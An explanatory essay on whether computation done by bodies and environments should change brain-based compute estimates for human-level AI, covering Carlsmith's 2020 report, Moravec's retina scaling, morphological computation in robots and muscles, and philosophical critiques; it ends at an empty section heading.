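# Does computation in bodies and environments change estimates of human-level AI requirements?

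## What brain-based compute estimates count, and where they stop

A brain-based compute estimate uses the human brain as evidence of how much computing power a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a person. The forecaster works out how much signalling goes on in a brain, converts it into arithmetic operations, and asks when computers that can do that much arithmetic will exist and what they will cost. The count includes only what happens inside the skull or close to it. But people also rely on their muscles, eyes and spinal cords, and on things around them such as pencils and kitchens. Some philosophers and roboticists argue that part of the work behind intelligent behaviour happens outside the brain. Even if they are right, whether the estimates need to change depends on what the estimates are for.

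The early forecasts projected when growing computer power would reach the brain's level. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec made such a forecast in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar ones. A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right software to do anything useful. Both men knew this and offered further arguments in response.

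Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, made a much more thorough estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Its purpose differed from Moravec's, because Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was investigating when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system and needed a brain figure as one input to her framework.

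### Running a system and training it

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. The numbers are large, so it helps to write them as powers of ten, with 1e15 meaning a one followed by fifteen zeros. Nobody in this field claims precision much better than a factor of ten.

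Besides fast arithmetic, a computer needs enough memory and enough bandwidth to move data around. Carlsmith assumes it has both, but in practice it may not. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the simulated connections, so he had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

Run-time compute is the number of operations per second that a finished system needs to run. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the system, so it is measured in FLOP rather than FLOP per second. The image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. The two quantities are linked because training a system involves running it many times. For example, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained on about 5 million games.

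Estimates based on the brain's signalling measure run-time compute. They don't directly measure training compute, but they feed into estimates of it, because a system that needs more compute to run also needs more for each round of practice. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, already distinguished the two. He imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, doing the learning once and copying the results into large numbers of cheaper machines.

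A brain-based estimate is an amount of compute that ought to be enough, given software that may be very hard to create, rather than the minimum needed. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter companion piece, compares this to planning a brick bridge over a river when the only existing bridge is made of steel. By working out how many bricks would do what the steel does, the builder might conclude that 100,000 are enough. That is not the smallest number that would work, and it would be odd to call 100,000 bricks "equivalent" to the steel. Paul Christiano, who advised the project, expected the gap between "enough" and "minimum" to be small for at least some tasks, because the brain's methods for those tasks are probably close to the best possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

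### Counting synapses

Carlsmith relies most on an approach that tries to estimate the computing power needed to model the brain's own mechanisms. Neurons, the main signalling cells, send electrical pulses called spikes down long fibres. At a synapse, the junction with another cell, an arriving spike can release chemicals that push the receiving neuron towards firing or away from it. The chemistry is so complicated that simulating every molecule would take an impractical amount of computing power. To make the estimate tractable, the approach assumes that a process inside a cell affects performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest.

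The estimate starts with the number of synapses. The brain has roughly 1e11 neurons (the best counts are nearer 86 billion), each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 1e14 to 1e15.

The firing rate is harder to estimate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used similar figures. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, largely because the brain's energy supply is limited. Lennie (2003), whom he follows, calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body does. Electrode recordings show higher rates, but they probably over-represent the most active neurons.

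The simplest model uses one operation per spike, which adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100, to cover complications such as how the voltage changes over time.

| Quantity | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Product (FLOP/s) | 1e13 | 1e17 |

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. A fairly simple model by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time, which comes to about 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. The more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain, and Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary. Learning might double the total if the brain's method takes as little compute as the gradient methods common in machine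 learning. Carlsmith's best guess is that slower chemical signals, non-neuronal cells and local electric fields add little to the total, even if some of them matter a good deal to how the brain works.

The FLOP-per-spike figure is the weakest entry in the table. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of a single detailed model neuron, and Carlsmith calculates that the network needs about 20 billion FLOP/s per cell. Scaled to the brain, that is around 1e21 FLOP/s, ten thousand times the table's highest estimate. The network may well be larger than necessary, but the neuroscientist Konrad Kording also told Carlsmith that a neuron might be equivalent to a small three-layer network, which would put the total near 1e20 FLOP/s.

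Stephen Larson went further and held that the evidence does not justify any conclusion. He works on simulating the nematode worm *C. elegans*, so his scepticism has some force. The worm has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of conditions.

The estimate could also be too high, because neurons may be redundant enough that modelling each one is unnecessary, and because evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds these reasons stronger than those for a higher estimate, but concedes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of compute is enough than that it is required. He also points out that the many earlier estimates, which run from about 1e12 to 1e17, mostly come from this same multiplication with different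 inputs. Their rough agreement is therefore weak support, since a flaw in the method would affect them all.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec takes a piece of neural tissue whose job a computer program can already do, measures how much computation the program needs, and scales that amount up to the size of the brain. This avoids having to estimate the computation done by individual neurons.

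Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres leave it, and each signals an edge or movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes roughly ten images a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections ten times a second would take 1e9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

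Most of the trouble is in that last multiplication. An earlier version of the estimate, which *Robot Predictions Evolution* recalls, scaled by the number of neurons and got 1e13. Moravec later defended scaling by size on the ground that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has estimated the cost of emulating brains, objected that the two tissues differ too much in structure for a comparison of volumes, and preferred to count neurons. Carlsmith ran the retina figure through several scaling rules:

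| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Whole brain (calculations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 |

The 1e9 figure is also open to challenge, since the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can anticipate movement, signal that an expected stimulus has failed to appear, and adapt to changing light. Estimates based on artificial networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells suggest 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, and hence 1e16 to 1e20 for the brain. Carlsmith counts this as weak evidence that the synapse-based range is too low. He is unsure how such networks would scale to a full retina, and suspects they use many more operations than necessary. He made a similar comparison between image classifiers and the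 visual cortex and got 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, using inputs he calls "very made-up".

Moravec's calculation gives a small example of how an estimate can leave out the body. The eye's lens forms an image before the retina processes it. The robot's camera also has a lens, so the comparison leaves out optics on both sides. That is fair as long as the machine has a camera. But Moravec then concludes that 1e14 instructions per second would match "overall human behavior", even though he scaled up only nerve tissue.

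### The 2020 figures

Carlsmith also estimated an upper limit from the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, so an ideal computer running on the same power could perform at most about 7e21 ordinary FLOP/s. This limit is not certain, because the brain may not work by anything like ordinary FLOPs, but several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is well below it.

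Combining the methods, he finds 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s a plausible range for the compute sufficient to match the brain's task performance. He thinks 1e15 is more likely than not enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. In an appendix, he gives more detailed probabilities for a narrower target, a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the role its counterpart plays in the brain. His median for that model is again around 1e15, with 60% of the probability between 1e13 and 1e17, about 15% below that range and about 25% above it.

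These are one careful person's subjective probabilities about unsettled science, and he presents them that way. Coefficient Giving now hosts the report with a notice that some of its content may be outdated, but the 2020 figures are unchanged.

When the report came out in 2020, existing hardware already covered most of its range. A V100 graphics processor, at roughly $10,000, could do up to 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, at about $1 billion, could do 4e17. If the estimates were right, machines fast enough to run a human-level system existed before anyone had built such a system. In that case, correcting the run-time figure by a factor of two or ten probably matters less than training and software.

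### The edge of the count

Carlsmith asked whether some number of FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task the brain can perform. He defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. His three examples are reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week, and getting a perfect score on fresh problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. The machine need not be conscious or do the task the way a brain does.

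He then notes that many tasks require more than a brain, since they may need something like a body or depend partly on information-processing outside the brain. For those tasks, he is interested only in the FLOP/s that would replicate "the brain's role".

The synapse count used in the multiplication includes only the brain's synapses. The total leaves out the spinal cord's neurons, as well as any contribution from springy tendons that steady a stride or paper that holds the digits in a long sum.

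An endnote in Open Philanthropy's edition explains why he was content to stop there. Carlsmith says that he has not engaged in depth with the literature on embodiment, meaning the importance of having a body for intelligence. At a glance he finds four main claims in it:

- The brain's computation is adapted to its physical environment, and the body constrains how the brain represents things.
- The body's shape can itself contribute to control, perception and even computation, and some information-processing and storage happens outside the head.
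- The body helps to coordinate thought with action.
- Advanced AI will not arrive until systems can learn by dealing with complex environments in real time, possibly through robot bodies.

He writes that all of this "may well be true" but doesn't undermine his project, because he is estimating the brain's contribution to performance that may well depend on the body too. He flatly rejects only the idea that a system without a body could not, even in principle, solve software problems, compete in mathematics or review papers.

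This defence of the number succeeds by definition, because nothing outside the brain can change an estimate of what the brain contributes. But a forecaster usually wants to know what a machine will need, and a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s and the right software has a substitute only for the brain. Where a person's body or surroundings did part of the job, the machine needs a comparable body, comparable tools, or extra computation to make up for lacking them. The brain-based estimate doesn't include that extra computation, so it gives the machine's full compute requirement only if the machine's body and surroundings help as much as a person's do.

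The compute needed to replace what a body does most directly affects estimates of run-time compute. It could be large, as when a robot with stiff legs has to calculate corrections that a human ankle makes by being elastic. It could also be close to zero, as when a program reviews a manuscript it receives as a file and doesn't need the eyes and hands a human reviewer uses. The plausible range already spans a factor of 10,000, so a modest addition would be small compared with the existing uncertainty.

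A synapse count is much more likely to underestimate training compute than run-time compute. If a system can learn certain skills only by acting in a world, its developers must either simulate the body and the world at every step of practice, which takes additional compute, or gather experience at the speed at which real robots move. The finished controller might still need little compute to run, so an accurate run-time figure would not show how much compute or time the training took. Comparisons with the computation in a human lifetime of learning have the same gap, because a child already has a body and a world and doesn't need to simulate them.

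The boundary also affects which tasks the estimate covers. Carlsmith's three examples all take in text and produce text. A compute budget that is ample for them may be a poor guide to what clearing a table or nursing a patient requires. Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement have been harder to automate than reasoning, is a reason not to assume that a system that can do the first kind of work can also do the second. Carlsmith's boundary works fairly well if "human-level AI" means AI that can do any desk job, but if it means AI that can do any job, the estimate has to include more.

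People who accept Carlsmith's arithmetic still take three main positions on what it leaves out. The first is that bodies and surroundings contribute to human performance, so a machine that lacks them will need more computation than the brain-based estimate. The second is that the estimate needs no correction, because it was only ever meant to cover the brain's share, and the rest is either small or easy to supply by other means. The third is that thinking itself depends on having a body, so no quantity of FLOP/s will give human-level intelligence to a system that has never had one.

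## The case that the body does part of the brain's work

Most of this case comes from robotics. Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard (2005), in *New Robotics*, argued that engineers get cheaper and more adaptable robots when they design the body along with the program. They used the term "morphological computation" for the idea that a body's shape and materials take over part of a computational task.

A controller sends commands to a body, and the resulting movement depends on the body's mass, friction and springiness as well as the commands. Some bodies turn a crude command into a useful movement, while others need constant correction, so the amount of control a task needs depends partly on the body. A human brain is large enough to control human legs, hands and eyes, but it would have more to do if it controlled stiff metal limbs.

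Others have tried to express the idea mathematically. Helmut Hauser and colleagues proposed a theory of springy bodies related to physical reservoir computing, which uses a physical object's motion to compute. Keyan Zahedi (who later published as Ghazi-Zahedi) and Nihat Ay looked for a way to measure how much the body contributes to a behaviour.

Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, also make an evolutionary argument. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy, which they take as a strong sign that evolution favours simple control. They add that migrating birds have smaller brains than their resident relatives. This evidence is suggestive at best, and weaker than the mechanical examples. A brain that uses so much energy creates selection pressure to save neurons, but humans kept theirs, so evidently much of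 its work could not be done elsewhere. The birds show that brains can shrink under pressure, but not that wings took over the lost functions.

### Walking with no controller

The best-known example is the passive dynamic walker, which the engineer Tad McGeer described in 1990. It is a pair of mechanical legs with no motor, sensor or processor, and it walks down a gentle slope with a natural-looking gait. *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-Motor Driven Models of Hopping Movements* (2016) gives an example with a slope of 3 degrees.

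One leg carries the weight and tips forward over its foot while the other swings through from the hip like a pendulum. When the swinging foot lands, the legs swap roles. Each landing loses some energy, and moving down the slope replaces it. If a step is slightly too fast, its landing loses more energy than the slope supplies, so the next step is slower. Small errors therefore shrink without anything having to detect them.

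The walker must be built carefully to work. Steve Collins built a version with arms, and Pfeifer and colleagues describe what its parts do. Wide, specially shaped feet limit sideways motion, and soft heels steady the landing. Arms that swing against the legs cancel the twist each stride produces, and a sideways arm movement counteracts leaning. A robot without these features would need a program to handle the same problems.

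The device is relevant to people because the forward swing of a human leg is also largely passive. When a person walks, the brain has to control the leg that bears the weight, but gravity mostly brings the other leg forward.

The walker needs no controller partly because it does so little. It stops working if the slope changes. Pfeifer and colleagues contrast it with Honda's humanoid robot, whose designers recorded human movements and programmed the robot to reproduce them. That took very complex control and wasted energy, but the robot could climb stairs, push a cart and open doors, none of which the walker can do.

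Robots with a few motors fall in between. Iida's four-legged Puppy ran with four motors that swung its hips and shoulders in a fixed rhythm. It had springs in its legs, a flexible spine and no sensors for balance or contact with the ground. The springs and the ground turned the rhythm into a stable run in which all four feet sometimes left the ground. Changing the delay between the front and hind legs varied the speed between 20 and 50 centimetres per second. Puppy therefore controlled its running with very little computation, though it relied on low friction between its feet and the floor.

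### Muscles that react before nerves can

People running on a rough path can't see every stone, and often notice one only when they step on it. A signal takes about 0.02 seconds to travel from the foot to the spinal cord and back. The nervous system cannot respond to the stone during that time, yet runners mostly stay upright.

A muscle's force depends on the nerve signal it receives, its length, and how fast that length is changing. An active muscle pulls harder when it is suddenly stretched and less hard when it shortens quickly. When the ground is higher than expected, the leg muscles stretch faster than they would have on flat ground, so they immediately resist more. Tendons also absorb part of the shock. The muscles' force changes in a direction that tends to correct the error, even though the nerve signal hasn't changed. Researchers call such responses "preflexes" because they come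 before any reflex.

Similarly, if you twist your right hand until the palm faces right and then let go, the arm turns back by itself. Pfeifer and colleagues argue that for ordinary movements the brain mainly sets how stiff the muscles are, and the muscles and tendons then handle much of the detail.

The runner's problem is delay, so a brain with ten times the computing power would still receive the signal too late. A human therefore needs the muscle's contribution, but a robot may not, because its electrical signals travel with almost no delay. A robot with fast sensors and motors can calculate the correction instead, using some run-time compute.

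### An eye arranged for flying forward

The third example is a sense organ, the housefly's eye. It has many small facets, each pointing in a slightly different direction. To detect motion, a simple circuit compares the signals from two neighbouring facets and responds if something passes the first and then, after a certain delay, the second.

As a fly moves forward, objects to its side sweep past quickly, while those nearly straight ahead barely seem to move. An object 30 degrees from the direction of flight crosses the fly's view at a quarter of the speed it will have when the fly draws level with it. If the eye's facets were evenly spaced, an object would take much longer to pass from one facet's view to the next at the front of the eye than at the side, so the fly would need differently tuned circuits for different directions.

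Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues found that the fly's facets are packed more densely towards the front. Images move more slowly there but have less distance to cover between facets, so the delay from one facet to the next is similar across the eye. With some idealisation, one type of circuit can serve the whole eye. The group built robots on this principle. In another experiment, researchers used artificial evolution to arrange the light sensors on real robots that had to keep a constant distance from an obstacle at their side, and a layout denser at the front worked.

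The benefit depends on how the animal moves. The uneven spacing of the facets doesn't help when a fly turns on the spot, because the whole scene then sweeps round at the same rate. The benefit is also hard to quantify. The spacing removes the need to tune many circuits differently, but the fly still has a circuit for each pair of neighbouring facets, so the number of operations per second may hardly change.

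### Measuring the body's share

These examples don't show how much of a behaviour to credit to the body. Zahedi and Ay (2013) proposed several measures of this in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, and later work has mostly used one of them. It involves three quantities: W, the present state of the world; A, the command the controller sends; and W′, the state of the world a moment later. "World" here includes the body as well as its surroundings, since both lie outside the controller.

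The measure is the information that W gives about W′ once A is known:

I(W′;W|A) = Σ p(w′,w,a) log₂ ( p(w′|w,a) / p(w′|a) )

The sum runs over all combinations of states and commands. The fraction compares two predictions of what happens next, one from the command and the present state together and the other from the command alone. If the command alone predicts just as well, the score is zero. (Zahedi and Ay also divide by the largest possible value, so that scores run from zero to one.)

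In a simple example, the world is a switch that is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller picks one of two commands by tossing a fair coin. The score is the amount by which learning the switch's present position reduces uncertainty about its next position, for someone who already knows the command.

| What the switch does | Uncertainty knowing the command (bits) | Uncertainty knowing the present position too (bits) | Score (bits) |
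|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the command and stays put | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always goes where the command sends it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays put or obeys, at random | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Stays on one command, flips on the other | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are what such a measure should give. The last is a problem because the switch gets the full score even though the command determines whether it moves. In *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015) dealt with this by splitting the score into two parts. One is information that only the world's state supplies, and the other is information that appears only when state and command are taken together. They suggested using the first part alone, which would give the flipping switch a score of zero.

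The measure can also miss a real contribution. Suppose commands have no effect on the switch, but the controller always sends one that matches the switch's present position. Knowing the command then means knowing the position, so learning the position adds nothing and the score falls to zero, even though the switch is still doing everything by itself.

A more basic weakness is that the score doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is useful. A stone rolling down a hill scores high because it has no controller and its present position and speed largely determine where it will be next. Zahedi and Ay acknowledge that their measures capture neither the complexity nor the quality of a behaviour. They also left out the controller's complexity, because their model case, the passive walker, has no controller to compare anything with. They concede that a purely mechanical device doesn't calculate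 in the ordinary sense, a dispute that matters more to the opposing case.

Zahedi and Ay's other model case is BigDog, a robot with four hydraulic legs that kept its footing on ice in a well-known video. They credit much of this to its mechanical design but acknowledge that they don't know how its control system works. Without that knowledge, nobody can tell from a video how much of the balancing was done in software, so some measure is needed.

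This measure is also hard to use for estimating compute, because it is in bits of predictability, which have no fixed conversion to FLOP. A high score means that the world's own dynamics shaped what happened, but a controller replacing those dynamics might need a great deal of arithmetic or almost none.

### Hopping on muscles and on motors

Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015) applied the measure to something closer to a real body in *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping*. They simulated a weight bouncing up and down on a single leg and gave the leg three different sources of force.

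The first was a realistic muscle, whose force varied nonlinearly with its length and speed, as in real muscle fibres. A simple reflex controlled it by feeding back a signal of the muscle's force after 15 milliseconds. The second was a simplified muscle with the same kind of reflex, but its force varied linearly with speed and did not depend on length. The third was an electric motor with a standard controller that made it follow the path recorded from the realistic muscle. The researchers adjusted all three to reach the same height of 1.07 metres, with the leg leaving the ground at 1 metre.

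They ran each model for 8 simulated seconds, recorded its state a thousand times a second and sorted each variable's values into 300 bins. As a check, they also calculated a second measure, the complexity of the movement minus the complexity of the controller.

| Model | I(W′;W\|A) (bits) | Movement minus controller complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic muscle | 7.219 | 7.310 |
| Simplified muscle | 4.975 | 5.153 |
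| Electric motor | 4.960 | 4.990 |

The simplified muscle and the motor both score about 31% lower than the realistic muscle on the main measure. The difference seems to come from the way real muscle produces force, because the simplified muscle used the same kind of reflex as the realistic one. Comparing only the realistic muscle with the motor would prove little, because they had different controllers as well as different mechanics.

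The scores during a hop are more informative than the averages. While the hopper is in the air, all three models have similarly high scores because gravity alone determines the motion. This is the same problem as with the rolling stone, and it inflates every average in the table. On landing, all three scores drop. Those of the simplified muscle and the motor stay low until the next take-off, while the realistic muscle's score recovers and peaks when the muscle is most contracted. *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a later analysis of muscle and motor models, where the muscle's score recovered sharply even while the control signal was still changing. The recovery is the best evidence here that muscle does something useful, since it happens while the leg is pushing against the ground.

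A related line of research measures more directly how much information a controller has to handle. In *Muscles Reduce Neuronal Information Load*, Haeufle, Wochner and colleagues (2020) made the control signals for simulated movements coarser and coarser, in time and in strength, until the movements failed. The coarsest signals that still worked gave the minimum information needed per second. In earlier work on hopping, Haeufle's group had found that a muscle needed almost 20 times less information than a motor. The 2020 study compared muscles with idealised motors that turn the joints directly, for walking and for pointing with an arm.

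| Movement | Commands to muscles (bits/s) | Sensor signals, muscle model (bits/s) | Commands to motors (bits/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1,490 | 1,290 | 3,280 |
| Pointing | 67.5 | 222.5 | 310.3 |

Controlling muscles still takes less information than controlling motors, but the advantage is much smaller than in hopping. The motors need a little over twice as much information for walking, and 1.4 to 4.6 times as much for pointing, depending on whether the comparison uses the muscle model's commands or its sensor signals. The walking figure also depends on how well the motor controller is tuned, since the second-best settings needed 6,460 bits per second. The factor of 20 came from a model with a single direction of movement, so the smaller ratios are probably a better guide to human bodies.

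Haeufle and colleagues stress that even these figures are only the minimums needed to avoid failure. They estimate that MABEL, a real two-legged robot, processes about 64,000 bits per second, roughly twenty times what their best motor-driven walker needed. Engineering habits can evidently affect how much information a robot processes more than the choice between muscles and motors does.

### How small a controller can be

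The most dramatic number in this literature concerns a simulated six-legged robot. According to a news item from the Santa Fe Institute, where Ay is a professor, the robot walked with the equivalent of 65 neurons, while a traditional approach that ignored its mechanics would have needed 1e14. The two numbers are answers to very different questions, so they don't show that a body can reduce the neurons needed by twelve powers of ten. If it could, brain-based estimates would be useless for anything that moves.

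The work behind them is the cheap-control study by Montúfar and colleagues, which treats a controller as a table that gives the probability of each possible command for every possible sensor reading. For most robots such a table would be enormous, but the body makes most of it irrelevant. Some readings never occur. In one example, a simulated creature in a maze has two eyes that could produce 64 combinations of readings, but the eyes overlap in what they detect, and only 15 ever occur. Many commands also lead to the same result, because a knee can move only a little in one time step, whatever the command.

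Many different tables therefore produce the same movement, and a controller needs to be able to represent only one of them. Montúfar and colleagues define the "embodied behaviour dimension", d, as the number of independent ways the behaviour itself can vary. This number is often far smaller than the number of independent entries in the table.

To turn this into a number of neurons, they chose a conditional restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with input units for the sensor readings, output units for the commands and hidden units in between. Each unit is either on or off, and connections run only between the hidden units and the other two groups. The output is random, with probabilities that depend on the input and the connection strengths. With more hidden units, the network can represent more complicated tables.

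They then compare two results about how many hidden units, m, are enough:

- To represent any table whatever, with k input units and n output units, it is enough to have m ≥ ½ · 2^k · (2^n − 1).
- To produce any behaviour in a chosen set, it is enough to have m ≥ |S| + d − 1, where |S| is the number of sensor readings that actually occur during those behaviours.

The first number grows exponentially with the number of inputs and outputs, while the second doesn't depend on them directly. The proof shows that any behaviour in the set can come from a table with at most |S| + d non-zero entries, and that a network with |S| + d − 1 hidden units can represent such a table.

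They simulated a six-legged walker with 12 joints, one shoulder and one knee per leg. The target was a tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three move forward. They divided each joint's sensor range and command range into 16 levels. Each range takes four on-off units to encode, so the 12 joints needed 48 input units and 48 output units.

They recorded the gait for 100,000 time steps and kept the most common sensor readings, enough to cover 80% of the data. That left 63 different readings. They estimated d at 3, which gives 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units. They acknowledge that the 80% cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, but they chose it before seeing how the networks performed.

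To test the prediction, they trained 100 networks at every size from 1 to 100 hidden units. Each network then controlled the robot in ten 30-second trials. The target gait covers 20.6 metres in that time, and the best networks came close to this distance at around 65 hidden units. This supports the figure of 65, but it reflects the best of many attempts at each size. A network with 65 hidden units has 6,353 adjustable numbers.

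The figure of 1e14 does not follow from the first result. With 48 inputs and 48 outputs, the formula gives about 4e28 hidden units. Montúfar and colleagues give a sharper form of the bound in the 2014 version of *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, which approaches half that number for large networks. Even their lower limit, below which no network of this type could represent every table, is about 8e26. The news item's number may come from the count of possible sensor readings, which is 16^12, or about 2.8e14. One hidden unit per reading would be enough for any controller that always gives the same command for the same reading.

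Each of these numbers is the size of a network that could represent any response to any sensor reading, including responses to combinations of joint angles the robot will never reach and sequences of commands that would make it twitch rather than walk. Montúfar and colleagues write that this kind of generality is "out of question" in realistic settings because it requires far more than the task needs.

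Their set-up includes a sensible alternative. They first produced the target gait with a controller that sent each joint a repeating wave, with the waves for different joints offset in time. It took no sensor input and needed hardly any computation. On the same robot body, an ordinary engineering solution to this walking problem therefore needed no more computation than the 65-unit network.

The number is small partly because the body rules out many readings and makes many commands equivalent, and partly because the robot was asked for only one gait instead of everything it could do. The readings this gait produces make up 63 of the terms in the sum. A robot that also had to turn, climb and recover from a push would encounter more readings and need a larger network. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, so it can't show how much computation the body saved.

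The theory may be more useful for understanding learning. A controller with fewer parameters should be easier to train, although Montúfar and colleagues leave open whether it would also handle new situations better. They haven't yet applied the theory to animals, which would require measuring how a real body filters its sensor readings and commands, and modeling the brain more realistically than a Boltzmann machine does.

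## The case that the brain count needs no correction

The walker, the muscles and the fly's eye all make a controller's job easier, but that doesn't show that any of them computes. If none of them does, a brain-based estimate may have no missing computation to add, regardless of Carlsmith's decision to count only the brain's share. Müller and Hoffmann (2017), in *What Is Morphological Computation?*, argue that bodies hardly ever compute. They accept that bodies are essential to behaviour but reject the idea that a body takes over computation from a brain. They were writing about animals and robots rather than AI forecasts, so using their argument to defend a compute estimate goes beyond what they claimed.

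### When a physical object computes

Müller and Hoffmann rely on a strict test that Horsman and colleagues proposed for whether any physical system computes. Someone must encode an abstract problem, such as multiplying two numbers, in the system's starting state, let the system change in a way they understand well, and read the answer from its final state. A slide rule passes this test. The user must also know the encoding beforehand, because otherwise anyone could drop a stone, time its fall and claim that the stone had computed the strength of gravity.

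The passive walker does not count as computing, because nobody encodes a problem in it or reads an answer from it. Its builders just want it to walk. Müller and Hoffmann apply the same test to the other well-known cases and sort them into bodies that make control easier, bodies that make perception easier, and bodies that compute.

| Case | What the body does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Passive walker | Turns a downhill slope into steps | Easier control |
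| RHex, a six-legged robot inspired by insects | Steadies itself mechanically after a disturbance | Easier control |
| Gecko foot | Clings to smooth walls | Easier control |
| Coffee-balloon gripper | Moulds itself round an object, then stiffens | Easier control |
| Fly's eye | Evens out the apparent motion of passing objects | Easier perception |
| Spring network, silicone octopus arm | Transforms a signal that a simple program then reads | Computing |

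One robot gripper is a bag of ground coffee on the end of an arm. The robot presses the bag onto an object and pumps out the air, which locks the grains in place. It can pick up steel springs or raw eggs without sensing their shape. A hand with fingers would need a program to choose a grip, but Müller and Hoffmann still don't count what the coffee and air pressure do as computation.

The gecko is the hardest case for the idea that bodies take over work from brains. Its toes have fine hairs that split into hundreds of finer tips, which get close enough to a wall for the weak attraction between molecules to hold the animal up. Without such feet, a gecko would fall off however large its brain was, so the feet can't be doing work that a brain would otherwise do.

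The fly's eye is harder to classify because it applies a definite mathematical transformation to the image, which leaves less for the fly's neurons to do. Müller and Hoffmann allow that a computational description suits the eye better than the walker. They still exclude the eye from the last class because the fly doesn't start with an abstract problem and encode it in the eye.

Müller and Hoffmann's most useful example is the centrifugal governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. An engineer could replace the governor with a speed sensor, a small computer and a motor on the valve. They say that this doesn't make the governor a computer. If it did, every process that a computer could replace would count as computation, and the word would no longer distinguish computation from other processes.

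### Computation that nobody has to do

The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski agrees about the walker but rejects the test. In *Morphological Computation* (2018), he points out that a homing missile that killed everyone who could use its output would still contain a working computer. His own test is whether a mechanism responds to information that a different physical medium could carry equally well. A thermostat passes because its threshold could be a voltage or a level of light in a fibre, while the walker fails because it depends on gravity and the physical properties of its parts. By this standard, sense organs can be part of a computing system, so his boundary for what counts as computing differs from Müller and Hoffmann's.

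Miłkowski's main argument is that bodies often remove the need for a computation instead of carrying it out. Female crickets find males by following their song. Their ears respond mostly to sounds between 4 and 5 kHz and are highly directional. A robot with an ordinary microphone picks up everything from 20 Hz to 20 kHz, so its program has to filter out the background noise. A robot with a copy of the cricket's ear doesn't pick up most of that noise. Miłkowski concludes that the ear removes the need for filtering rather than doing the filtering itself.

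Someone who believes in morphological computation could reply that the ear is a filter made of living tissue instead of software. It's hard to see what experiment would settle this, since the robot with the cricket's ear would need a simpler program under either description.

Miłkowski also doubts that bodies offer free computing power. An engineer named Paul designed a robot whose mechanics computed XOR, a logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of two inputs is true. Electronic parts could do this faster and with less energy. Miłkowski would be surprised if muscles, which evolved to move things, computed much faster than neurons, which evolved to compute.

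Miłkowski backs this up with complexity theory, the study of how the effort of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Most differences in hardware don't matter in this theory because they only multiply the effort by a constant. This part of his argument doesn't help a forecaster much, because even the width of Carlsmith's plausible range would be negligible by that standard. He himself mentions a case in which the difference is more than a constant. To simulate the interactions among n particles, a computer needs a number of steps proportional to n², whereas real particles all interact at once. He leaves open whether robots can make practical use of this.

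### Soft bodies as calculators

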